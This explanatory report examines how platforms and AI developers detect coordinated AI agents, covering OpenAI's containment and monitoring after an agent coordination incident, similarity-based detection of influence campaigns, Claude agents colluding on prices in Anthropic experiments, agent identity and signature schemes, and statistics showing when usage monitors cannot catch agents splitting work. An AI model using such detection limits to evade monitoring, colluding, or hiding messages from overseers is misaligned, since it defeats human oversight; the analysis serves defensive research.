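OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment where the incident happened and restricted its agents' network connections. It plans several independent barriers, so that agents cannot escape by getting past just one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, says the company has strengthened containment and used its strongest models to look for weaknesses, including by trying to communicate between isolated tasks.

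OpenAI has also extended the monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, then uses AI reviewers and investigators, and finally involves human staff. OpenAI is also adding more sensors to its shared systems. Under its planned incident response rules, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs could be a reason to escalate.

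OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. After a severe alert, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This reverses the approach of June 27, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

The new rule will probably interrupt some harmless experiments, but a developer can accept more false alarms in its own tests than a bank can among its customers. If only one pause in 20 stopped a dangerous group, the other 19 would delay some research, whereas wrongly closing 19 bank accounts could ruin several businesses. However, frequent interruptions could lead staff to dismiss alerts too quickly or raise the threshold, much as U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number its investigators could handle.

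## Telling coordinated accounts from accounts that merely act alike

METR could establish that OpenAI's agents had worked together because it had their messages. A social media platform that suspects a hidden campaign rarely has such records, so its main evidence is that the accounts behave alike. This evidence is weaker because people who have never been in contact also share the same news and post at the same times. AI agents make the problem worse because copies of one model often make the same choices without contact.

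### Building a network from similar behaviour

A payment graph starts with recorded transfers between accounts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, infer the links from similar behaviour instead. They applied their method to five influence campaigns, on subjects that included US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrencies. It works as follows:

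1. List each account's traces, such as the links it shared, the images it posted or the times at which it was active.
2. Give each trace a weight, which is higher if few accounts have that trace.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, from 0 to 1.
4. Keep only the strongest links between accounts, such as the top 0.5% or 1%.
5. Treat accounts that the remaining links connect, directly or through other accounts, as a group.

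Suppose 1,000 accounts are discussing an election, and accounts A, B and C each share three web pages. The weight of a page is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of accounts that shared it.

| Page | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page news story | 500 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| Popular music video | 100 | 1 | A, C |
| Popular football clip | 100 | 1 | B |
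| Obscure blog post | 10 | 2 | A, B |
| Another obscure blog post | 10 | 2 | C |

The usual measure, cosine similarity, is

similarity = (sum of the squared weights of the pages both accounts shared) / (*L*<sub>1</sub> × *L*<sub>2</sub>),

where *L* is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of all the pages an account shared. Here *L*<sup>2</sup> is 0.09 + 1 + 4 = 5.09 for every account. The similarity of A and B is therefore (0.09 + 4) / 5.09 = 0.80. For A and C it is (0.09 + 1) / 5.09 = 0.21, and for B and C it is 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.5, only A and B would form a group. A has two pages in common with B and two with C, so without the weights the two pairs would be equally similar.

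The method assumes that independent accounts rarely share unusual traces, but two independent accounts might share them because they subscribe to the same newsletter. Keeping a fixed share of the links also guarantees that some will remain, even if nobody is coordinating. For example, if all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 accounts were at least slightly similar, keeping the top 0.5% would leave about 2,500 links.

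### Fans, activists and uncertain labels

Pacheco and colleagues checked by hand how many of the accounts they had found were suspicious. Their false positives included activists, and people who had used the same website's share button, which can give many posts the same text. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) gives online fandoms as another example of coordination that is harmless and authentic. If a fan club asks its members to post about a new album at noon, a detector that flags them has correctly detected coordination. Deciding whether the accounts are genuine is harder, and *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination.

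Detectors look better when researchers test them only against random accounts. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) also compared campaigns with members of the US Congress, British MPs and academics, who often promote the same messages as their colleagues. They trained a classifier to distinguish these communities from ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed mostly to governments. Its F1 score was 98% on new activity by campaigns it had already seen, but 71% on unfamiliar campaigns and communities, mainly because of false positives. The lower score is more relevant to a platform that wants to discover new campaigns.

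The labels in such tests have the same weakness as those in bank records, because they count undetected campaigns as innocent. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) treats the accounts that Twitter removed as the complete list of correct answers. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) warns that its supposedly innocent accounts may include cryptocurrency spammers.

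### How alike independent accounts would be

A better test compares two accounts' similarity with the similarity expected if they were independent. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) did this in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* for 26 labelled influence operations and seven kinds of action, such as reposting a post or using a hashtag. They measured the average time between two accounts' actions on the same item, then made 100 versions of the data with the times redrawn at random. The p-value is roughly the share of these versions in which the two accounts acted at least as close together as in the real data.

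The result depends on how one redraws the times. One version draws them from each account's normal hours, so two accounts are not suspicious just because both post in the evening. Another draws them from the times at which anyone acted on the same item, which allows for posts that spread quickly. Two accounts reposting a video two minutes apart is striking if others reposted it over several weeks, but not if most did so within ten minutes. For most kinds of action, the way the times were redrawn changed whether the theory predicted that an operation would be easy, hard or impossible to detect.

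Iannucci and colleagues could almost always find a group of accounts that acted together significantly more than chance would predict, even when the group was not the labelled operation. Finding such a group is therefore poor evidence of a campaign.

They also calculated how strong the evidence must be. Suppose *k* of *n* accounts are coordinating, and let *μ* be the amount by which the average of −ln(*p*) for pairs within the group exceeds 1, its average for independent pairs. For small groups, no test is reliable if *μ* is below about

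√[2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)].

For five accounts among 100,000, the limit is 2.2, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.04 per pair. For 50 accounts, it is 0.56, or a typical p-value of 0.21. The typical p-value for independent accounts is 0.37. Larger groups are easier to detect because they contain many more pairs, so weak evidence from each pair adds up. Combining four independent and equally informative kinds of behaviour would halve the limit.

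Weak evidence of coordination can be combined reliably only if the baseline includes every innocent reason for agents to act alike. If 50 agents run on the same model and the baseline ignores this, all 1,225 pairs will look slightly suspicious, and together they may look like strong evidence of coordination.

### AI-run accounts that vary their wording

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, September 2026) reported that hundreds of AI agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents also wrote the posts and coordinated the messages, with little human involvement. A summary of the article, *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), says nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts in the Iranian campaign. An Israeli company, IntelEye, used agents to control thousands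 of accounts in what it called a safety experiment. Meta says it detected and removed most of those accounts.

Coordinated accounts can be harder to recognise than older bots, although officials described the campaigns as crude. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that such accounts now adjust the time between posts and imitate the language of genuine communities.

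*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much this matters by adding fictional campaigns to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels, most of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote the campaigns, each of which had 5 to 20 channels. The table shows the AUC of several signals for ranking campaign channels above real ones, where guessing gives 50%.

| Signal | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
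|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 100% | Reworded posts: 36–53% |
| Same links | Posts with a shared link: 100% | Posts without links: no better than guessing |
| Same posting times | Posts within five minutes: 95–97% | Posts spread over six hours: 42–54% |
| Similar words | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 86–93% | Reworded posts with vague claims: 74–80% |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 100% | One campaign post a day: 87–94% |

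Comparing meanings worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But the high AUC for the quieter campaigns is misleading. On average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch eight channels, or 80% of the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag roughly 32 innocent channels, about 17% of the real ones.

These errors were more common in some political communities than in others. The detector flagged about 30% of channels in one alternative political community, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so the percentages are rough. The detector mostly flagged channels that relay the same sources, so a platform that used it could penalise some political communities far more than others.

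In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. The agency varied the tone for different audiences, but on one day in September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which alerted Anthropic. All the sites shared hosting, which let Anthropic connect them to a single operator. The shared hosting was stronger evidence than the similar articles, since independent newspapers often publish nearly the same wire story at once.

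### When the innocent accounts also run on AI

In a second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced 100 of the real channels with simulated ones that all ran on one language model. By the detector's measure, the typical innocent channel became about 40 times as similar to other channels. Campaigns that the detector had found perfectly among real channels became almost indistinguishable from innocent channels, with an AUC of about 60%. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, the detector had to flag more than half of the innocent ones. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in this test, which explains part of the decline.

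Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments in which groups of Claude agents behaved alike. It helps to separate three explanations for this behavior. In coordination, agents adjust to each other through messages or a common plan. In tacit collusion, they watch each other's actions and avoid competing, without agreeing to do so. In coincidence, they respond the same way to the same situation and take no account of each other.

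Thirty agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop", though nobody had suggested the name. They probably chose it independently, because coordinating agents would have had good reason to choose different names. In a writing experiment, agents in several separate runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Contact between agents is an even less likely explanation for that match.

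A similarity network would lead to the opposite conclusion. If only 18 of a platform's 100,000 agents had used the branch name, this trace would get a high weight because it is so rare, and the network would have strong links between all 153 pairs of these agents.

**Sharing a queue.** Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This was also coincidence, in the sense that each agent responded to the same shortage in the same way. Every request made the queue more crowded for the other agents, and the group gained nothing from this. Coordination would have helped them, and Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for using such a system.

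In the third experiment, three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost sold goods in a simulated market, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is explicit collusion. Anthropic then removed all direct channels, and the agents used a public list of prices to match each other to the penny.

Anthropic calls this collusion too, and tacit collusion is the most likely explanation. Idowu and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which much simpler pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. But matching prices alone don't prove collusion. If the wholesale cost is $10 and competition is fierce, every seller may end up charging about $10. If they all charge $15, they may be colluding, or they may share a habit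 of adding 50%. Anthropic did not publish the prices the agents settled on without a private channel.

Coordination can also make agents behave less alike. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find software flaws, the agents learned to specialise in different kinds. A monitor that checked only for similar behaviour might flag the 18 agents with the same branch name and miss a group that had divided up its work.

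All of these agents ran on Claude models, and many had nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

An operator can estimate how much similarity to expect without coordination by running the same model on the same task in isolation. Suppose it runs 200 isolated copies of the game-building agent and 60% of them choose the name "mvp-game-loop". It should expect about 18 of 30 agents to choose that name without any contact. If only 5% of the isolated copies chose it, the operator would expect one or two, and 18 would be strong evidence that the agents had copied each other or received a common instruction.

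A company can build this baseline for its own agents because it can reproduce their model, instructions and tools. A shop or social media platform usually does not know what these are. It could use past behaviour as the baseline instead, as Iannucci and colleagues do, but this would be less accurate when a new model or an unusual event changed how everyone acted.

Another test is to change conditions for randomly chosen agents and observe the others. In the pricing experiment, Anthropic could hide the public price list in some rounds. Tacit colluders would no longer notice if a rival undercut them, so each would have a reason to lower its price. Agents that shared a habit of adding 50% would keep charging $15. Khilar's delayed answers use the same principle to find accounts that share software. But such experiments can inconvenience customers, and a platform may need many of them to detect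 a small effect.

Communication records provide the most direct evidence of coordination, if they exist. They have to cover shared files and public pages as well as messages, because agents can coordinate through a price list without contacting each other privately. But a record of contact doesn't prove that the contact affected what the agents did. Two agents may exchange messages about one task and then make the same choice on another because they run on the same model. A lack of suspicious messages doesn't rule out coordination either, since Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid secret messages in ordinary text.

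The table shows what each test would probably find.

| Explanation | Do isolated copies act the same way? | Does changing one agent's conditions affect the others? | Do the agents exchange relevant messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination by message | Less often | Yes | Yes |
| Tacit collusion | Less often | Yes | No |
| Coincidence | Yes | Usually not | No |
| A principal gave every agent the same instructions | Yes, if the copies receive them too | Usually not | No |

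The last two rows are the same because agents don't need to communicate if a principal tells each of them what to do. If 50 agents are each told to spend $100 at one shop, isolated copies with the same instructions would also spend $100 there. These tests can detect contact between agents, so they cannot rule out coordination by the person who deployed the agents. Ruling that out requires evidence about who owns the agents and what instructions they received.

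Agents that merely act alike usually don't affect one another, but they can when they compete for something scarce, such as capacity in a job queue. Slowing down one agent would then leave more capacity for the others, even though none of them was trying to influence the rest.

### Acting on the total whatever the cause

One objection to all this testing is that the cause often does not matter. The 2.4 million requests made the queue almost useless even though nobody had planned this. The queue's operator could have limited how often each agent asked for access without investigating motives, and waiting for proof of coordination would have prolonged the problem.

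Competition authorities sometimes act on this basis. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which container shipping companies publicly announced future price increases. The European Commission did not fine them but made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. This made it harder for the companies to follow each other's prices, whether or not they had an agreement. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), a penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated tacit collusion between pricing programs. Such a penalty could also punish a seller with unusually high costs, and it might miss sellers that charge identical prices, because none of them is above the average.

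The objection is strongest when there is a measurable total and the response is mild. It is weaker for social media, where 5,000 people who post the same opinion have not exceeded any limit. A campaign is deceptive because one operator is posing as 5,000 people, so the platform has to ask whether the accounts are genuine.

Even for spending, a cap on the total is justified only if there is a reason to treat the agents as a group. A joint cap of $1,000 on 50 agents that each try to spend $100 is reasonable if one company owns them all. If they belong to 50 separate customers who saw the same discount, the payment provider will approve the first 10 purchases and refuse the other 40 customers only because they came later. The operator of a shared queue can instead divide capacity equally between customers, but only if it knows which accounts belong to each customer.

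## Linking agents to the people responsible for them

A service that enforces an aggregate limit has to decide which activity to count together. US banks combine a day's cash deposits when they know the depositors are acting for the same person. A service that deals with AI agents can group their activity in several ways.

| Add up by | Who issues it | How to get another | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
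| Account | The service | Sign up again, often with just a new email address | Activity at that service |
| Payment method | A bank or card company | Open another card account, or pay through a reseller | Who pays, which may not be the user |
| Verified person or company | A government, or a company that checks documents | Register a company, or borrow someone's identity | A legal identity, at least to whoever checks it |
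| Model instance | The AI provider, or whoever runs the agent | Start a new conversation | Which system is acting, but not for whom |
| Delegation chain | Each system that starts or instructs an agent | Start an agent outside the chain | Who set the task and which agents worked on it |

Accounts are the easiest way to link agents to the people responsible for them, but each account covers only one service. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an access token for one shop cannot connect an agent's purchases there with its purchases elsewhere, or with those of other agents it has created.

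A model instance is roughly one conversation between a user and an AI system. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, count even a regenerated answer as a new instance, so a limit on each instance is just another per-agent limit. Adding up usage by model is too broad. Agents from the same release share a digital fingerprint of the model, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes, so the total would combine all the customers who use it.

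A delegation chain records who started or instructed each agent, back to a person or company. It can connect agents at different services, but a user can easily break it by copying the text of one conversation into a new one by hand. The new agent will then have no recorded link to the old one.

The verified person or company comes closest to the principal. The other options are mostly useful for finding out which agents share a principal.

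### Proposals for agent IDs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed giving each agent an identifier with an attached card of further information. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that this information include the system's documentation, its past incidents, and links to any agents that created it or that it created.

In one example, a user tells an agent to make scam calls. The agent creates sub-agents at several AI providers, and the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and ask its provider who the user was.

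The telephone company could use the same links to enforce a limit before anyone complained. If 40 sub-agents each made 25 calls, it could see that 1,000 calls came from one source, without learning the user's name.

An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the service, invent one and attribute it to a trusted provider, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures make all three attacks harder. But if an ID system fails, investigators may accuse the innocent user whose ID the attacker copied, so the 2024 paper advises against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

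The 2025 paper adds identity binding, which means verifying a person or company (the principal) and linking it to an agent. It works like a car's number plate, which everyone can see, while the registry holds the driver's name. An intermediary could hold principals' names and release them only to someone with a legal reason to ask. To enforce an aggregate limit, a service needs to know only whether two agents have the same principal.

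A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

### From a key to a verified request

Web Bot Auth is a scheme for signing the requests that agents and other bots send to websites. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI use it, according to *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioner's guide. The process below follows Meunier and Major's August 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* instructions. The operator is the company that runs the agent's software.

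1. The operator generates two linked keys. It signs requests with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public one.
2. It publishes the public key at a web address it controls. It may also publish a card that describes its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect, in a format proposed by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*.
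3. When a user sends the agent to a shop, the agent's software signs the request. The signature covers at least the shop's address and an expiry time. The software also attaches the address of the public key.
4. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the shop can allow, limit or block requests from that operator's address.

An example request in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* lists chatgpt.com as the operator's address and has a signature that is valid for one hour. These fields do not identify the user.

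Suppose a shop sells at most two concert tickets per operator address, and 50 agents try to buy two each. A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at a given address. Meunier and Major leave the authentication of human users and the definition of delegation out of scope. The shop therefore cannot count how many tickets the agents are buying for the same person or organization.

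| Who sent the agents | What the shop sees | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, through one operator | 50 requests from one address | 2, so 49 innocent customers get none |
| One person, through one operator | 50 requests from one address | 2 |
| One person, through five operators | 10 requests from each of five addresses | 10 |
| One person, running the agents at 50 addresses | One request from each of 50 addresses | 100 |

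The shop cannot tell the first two cases apart. The last case is easy to arrange because an operator can abandon an address and set up another. The draft includes nothing to prevent this and even allows several addresses on one domain.

The draft lets an operator sign additional information, so the operator could partly solve the problem by including a code that stays the same whenever a particular user's agents visit a particular shop. The shop could then sell two tickets to each of the 50 people in the first case and only two to the person in the second, without knowing anyone's name. The shop would have to trust the operator to assign the codes honestly, and a person could still use several operators.

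Cloudflare's *Signed agents* describes a category for agents that act for individual users, such as one that books a flight, but these agents use the same kind of signature. The scheme is also not yet a standard. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, had planned to submit specifications for approval in April 2026, but at the end of August it had not adopted any of the three drafts, according to *Verify an AI Agent*.

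### Payments and spending authority

Payment credentials come closer to identifying the principal, because a bank normally knows who its cardholders are. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that customers of two banks can use it to authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop, the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank can all tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe offer similar systems.

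The cardholder's bank could therefore add up what all of a customer's agents spend on its cards, but not what they spend on cards from other banks. Payment credentials also don't limit free activity, such as searching a website.

An agent's authority to spend can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. To prevent this, the payment software should check the current limit at the moment of purchase. In decentralised systems, where no central provider can announce that a credential is no longer valid, issuers usually make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

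### Impostors and agents in disguise

Most websites still identify software largely by the name it gives, which anyone can copy. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Cequence that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits during one week in October from software using the name of a popular AI agent. All the visits went to the sign-in page and ended in errors. The visitors were credential-stuffing bots, which try large numbers of stolen usernames and passwords.

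The impostor made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week. A marketplace that totaled visits under each agent's name would have blamed the wrong company, and blocking that name would have shut out the real agent's users.

Signatures would have exposed the impostor if the real agent signed its requests and the marketplace checked the signatures. But someone who intercepts a signature that covers only the shop's address can reuse it for other requests to the same shop until it expires. The draft recommends adding a one-time code to prevent this, but the code only helps if the shop checks that it hasn't been used before.

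Signatures don't help with agents that don't identify themselves. In September, a new personal agent began visiting a telecoms company's website while posing as an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks it was sending 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day. Its traffic stood out from customers' traffic when a new browser version was released. Customers took about two weeks to update, but about 98% of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its browsers together.

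The update linked the requests to one operator but not to the people the operator served. That mattered less here because the agent signed in to customers' existing accounts. The company could therefore still add up each customer's activity. The company judged the traffic harmless and let it continue under monitoring.

Cequence advises websites to judge visitors by what they do and to save extra checks for risky actions such as payments. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits, about one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, so checking only those would leave most visits alone. But judging behaviour works better for detecting an attack on a sign-in page than for showing that 50 well-behaved buying agents work for the same person.

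### The vantage-point problem

Even reliable IDs are of little use if nobody can compare them. Suppose one person's 50 agents each buy a games console, with five agents buying from each of ten shops. If the shops all sell through one marketplace, its operator can see all 50 purchases, but if each shop has its own website, each sees only five buyers.

Reid and colleagues describe open environments, such as the public web, as missing a vantage point, because there is no operator to see the whole pattern of interactions or impose rules. A platform operator sits between participants, so it can map their interactions and look for groups. It can also set conditions for joining, such as requiring every company to link its agents to a verifiable principal, sign records of what they do and share monitoring data.

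They suggest that organisations could volunteer to monitor together, combine summaries of their data, or use statistical methods designed for incomplete information. All of these are at an early stage, and it is unclear who would run them. If some organisations don't take part, the share of evidence lost is also larger than the share of organisations missing. If five of the ten shops took part, they would see 25 of the 50 agents but only 300 of the 1,225 pairs, so a method that looks for similar pairs would have about a quarter of the evidence.

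Open environments also lack a trusted issuer of IDs, which Douceur argued is necessary. AI companies can issue IDs to their own agents, but have little reason to vouch for agents that people run themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest as a model Let's Encrypt, a free service that made website security certificates nearly universal. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to build an equivalent for agents, but none has taken on the job.

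*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes having agents trade in a controlled market, separated from the open internet, where they can be observed in one place. To enter, an agent would need a permanent cryptographic ID in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The same rule would apply to agents created by other agents, so the market could total the activity of all of an owner's agents. It would also monitor the graph of interactions for groups that were gaining too much capability or power.

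Some of their other measures would work even without linking agents to the people responsible for them. The market could charge a small fee for each interaction. At one cent per request, a million requests cost $10,000 whether one agent sends them or 1,000 do. Agents could also have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work, which would make it expensive to run many agents at once. A rich principal could still afford both the fees and the deposits.

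The proposal replaces the open environment with one that has an operator, so it does not solve the problem for a shop on the open web. Many of the measures also do not yet exist in practice. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such a market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, and each connection to that world weakens the market's separation from it.

### Privacy, exclusion and control

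A permanent ID would let services track an agent across the internet, much as cookies let them track people. A long-running personal agent's history could reveal a lot about its owner. Hackers could steal the database that links IDs to users, or a government could demand it. In a 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

It may be possible to enforce some limits without identifying anyone. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets websites limit bots' requests without tying a request to a particular sender. A simple scheme with this aim could give each verified person 100 single-use tokens a day that the issuer could not later link to them. Each request would use one token, so a person's agents could make 100 requests a day between them, however many agents there were. The drawback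 is that nobody could trace the requests after an incident.

Someone would still have to check that each person received only one allowance. The usual methods rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and some people have none of these. A monitor's false-positive rate would not include them, because the service would turn them away before they did anything. If 2% of 100,000 customers could not pass the check, the service would exclude 2,000 people, about twice as many as a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag. People who run their own agents could also lose access unless they had an easy way to obtain IDs.

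Verified people can rent out their identities, as some smurfs do with their bank accounts. The 2024 paper suggests that fear for their reputation might deter them, but acknowledges that it is hard to stop someone from buying something and handing it over. If a service capped each verified person at $100 a day and an identity cost $5 a day to rent, spending $5,000 in a day would require 50 identities and $250 in rent. That is affordable but no longer nearly free, and whoever runs the agents would also have to find 50 people who will keep quiet, as money launderers do.

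Whoever keeps the register of IDs could decide which agents may do business. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accuses Cloudflare of making itself the arbiter of signed agents. The protocol doesn't require an arbiter, since any website can check a signature itself, and the working group promises in its charter to avoid bottlenecks. But websites that leave the checking to Cloudflare give it influence over which agents they accept. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of a central register and use it as a weapon.

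A register can also fail through carelessness. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the websites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Because of these risks, the 2024 paper recommends limited experiments. It suggests requiring IDs mainly where agents can do the most harm, such as in large financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs use other services under tighter limits. Those limits would be hard to set. A limit on each unidentified agent would not restrict someone who ran many of them. If a website instead capped all unidentified agents at a combined 10,000 requests a day, one person's agents could use up the whole allowance and leave none for others who wanted to stay anonymous.

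## A worked example of setting the alarm for 10,000 agents

A platform without reliable IDs has to look for evasion in what the agents do. This example shows how much it could learn from usage alone. The numbers are invented, except where a source is named.

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 agents and limits each to 200 requests a day. An ordinary agent sends 100 requests a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The platform turns each agent's daily count into a usage score:

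score = (requests − 100) / 20.

Ordinary scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the example assumes they follow a normal distribution. One principal has a job of 2,000 requests, far more than a single agent may send, and spreads it over 200 agents. Each sends ten requests on top of its usual work, which raises its average score by 0.5. If the platform flagged every agent with a score above 3, it would flag about 13 innocent agents and one evasive agent.

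### Adding up everyone's scores

The platform could add up all 10,000 scores instead. When scores are independent, their variances add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The evasive agents raise the sum by 200 × 0.5 = 100. The z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above the expected value, is therefore

*z* = 200 × 0.5 / √10,000 = 1.

This does not stand out from ordinary variation, because the z-score is at least 1 on 16% of ordinary days. An alarm at 1.64 would go off on 5% of ordinary days and only 26% of days with evasion.

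Waiting helps if the evasion continues. If each day's fluctuations are independent, the z-score grows with the square root of the number of days. After 11 days it would reach 3.3, which would give the platform a 95% chance of detection. Khilar derives the more general result that shrinking the difference between evasive and ordinary traffic delays detection but does not prevent it, as long as some difference remains.

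However, the platform would need to know the ordinary average very accurately. The extra 2,000 requests are 0.2% of the daily total, so ordinary growth of 0.2% would look the same.

### When the agents are already linked

If the platform already knows that the 200 agents belong together, for example because they share a payment card, it can ignore the other 9,800. The standard deviation of the sum falls from 100 to √200, or about 14, and

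*z* = 200 × 0.5 / √200 = 0.5 × √200 = 7.1.

The chance of such a high score without evasion is less than one in a trillion. For a linked group of *m* evasive agents, the z-score is 0.5√*m*, so a group of 11 would have about a 50% chance of setting off an alarm set at 1.64.

The links do not have to be perfect. If the platform linked only 100 of the evasive agents and wrongly added 100 innocent ones, the z-score would be 100 × 0.5 / √200 = 3.5. That would still be strong evidence if the platform had checked no other groups.

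### The cost of searching many groups

A platform usually has many possible groups to check, because agents may share a card, an internet address, a supplier or a working pattern. With a million candidate groups, an alarm level of 1.64 would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the platform can allow each group a false-alarm chance of 5% divided by a million, or one in 20 million. This raises the alarm level to 5.33.

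The evasive group has a 50% chance of being detected when its average z-score equals the alarm level. Setting 0.5√*m* = 5.33 gives *m* = (5.33 / 0.5)<sup>2</sup>, or about 114 agents.

| Candidate groups | Alarm level | Agents needed for a 50% chance of detection | Agents needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 11 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 61 | 123 |
| 1 million | 5.33 | 114 | 195 |
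| 1 billion | 6.47 | 168 | 264 |

Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, study the same problem of a hidden group with raised scores. Their results imply that the highest z-score among *N* innocent groups is on average at most √(2 ln *N*). This bound grows slowly with *N*, so a longer list of candidates is often worthwhile if it is more likely to include the evasive group.

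The list can't include every possible group, because there are about 10<sup>424</sup> ways to choose 200 agents from 10,000. The platform also has to choose the groups without looking at their usage, because the 200 busiest of 10,000 innocent agents would have a z-score of about 34.

Iannucci and colleagues had a similar problem because they searched for influence operations without a list of candidates. When they combined the different kinds of action, their theory predicted that most operations would be easy to detect. But the groups their method picked out were mostly innocent accounts, with a median precision between 4% and 22%, depending on the baseline. The theory assumed that innocent accounts act independently once the baseline captures ordinary patterns, but the innocent accounts in the real data did not.

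### What a correlation of 0.01 does

Innocent agents may also be busy on the same days. Suppose the ordinary fluctuations of any two agents have a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. Nobody would notice this in a single pair, but 200 agents form 19,900 pairs. The variance of the sum of *m* scores rises from *m* to *m* + 0.01*m*(*m* − 1), so the z-score of a linked group becomes

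*z* = 0.5√*m* / √(1 + 0.01(*m* − 1)).

For 200 agents, the z-score is 4.1 instead of 7.1. As the group grows, the z-score approaches 0.5 / √0.01 = 5 but never exceeds it. The alarm level for a million candidate groups is 5.33, so the chance of detecting a group is always below 37%, however large the group is.

| Correlation | *z* for 200 agents | Upper limit on *z* | Agents needed for a 50% chance of detection |
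|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | None | 114 |
| 0.001 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 128 |
| 0.005 | 5.0 | 7.1 | About 260 |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 5.0 | Impossible |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Impossible |

A platform that ignored the correlation would calculate higher z-scores for innocent groups as well as for evading ones. If all one million candidates were innocent groups of 200, it would get about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of one every 20 days.

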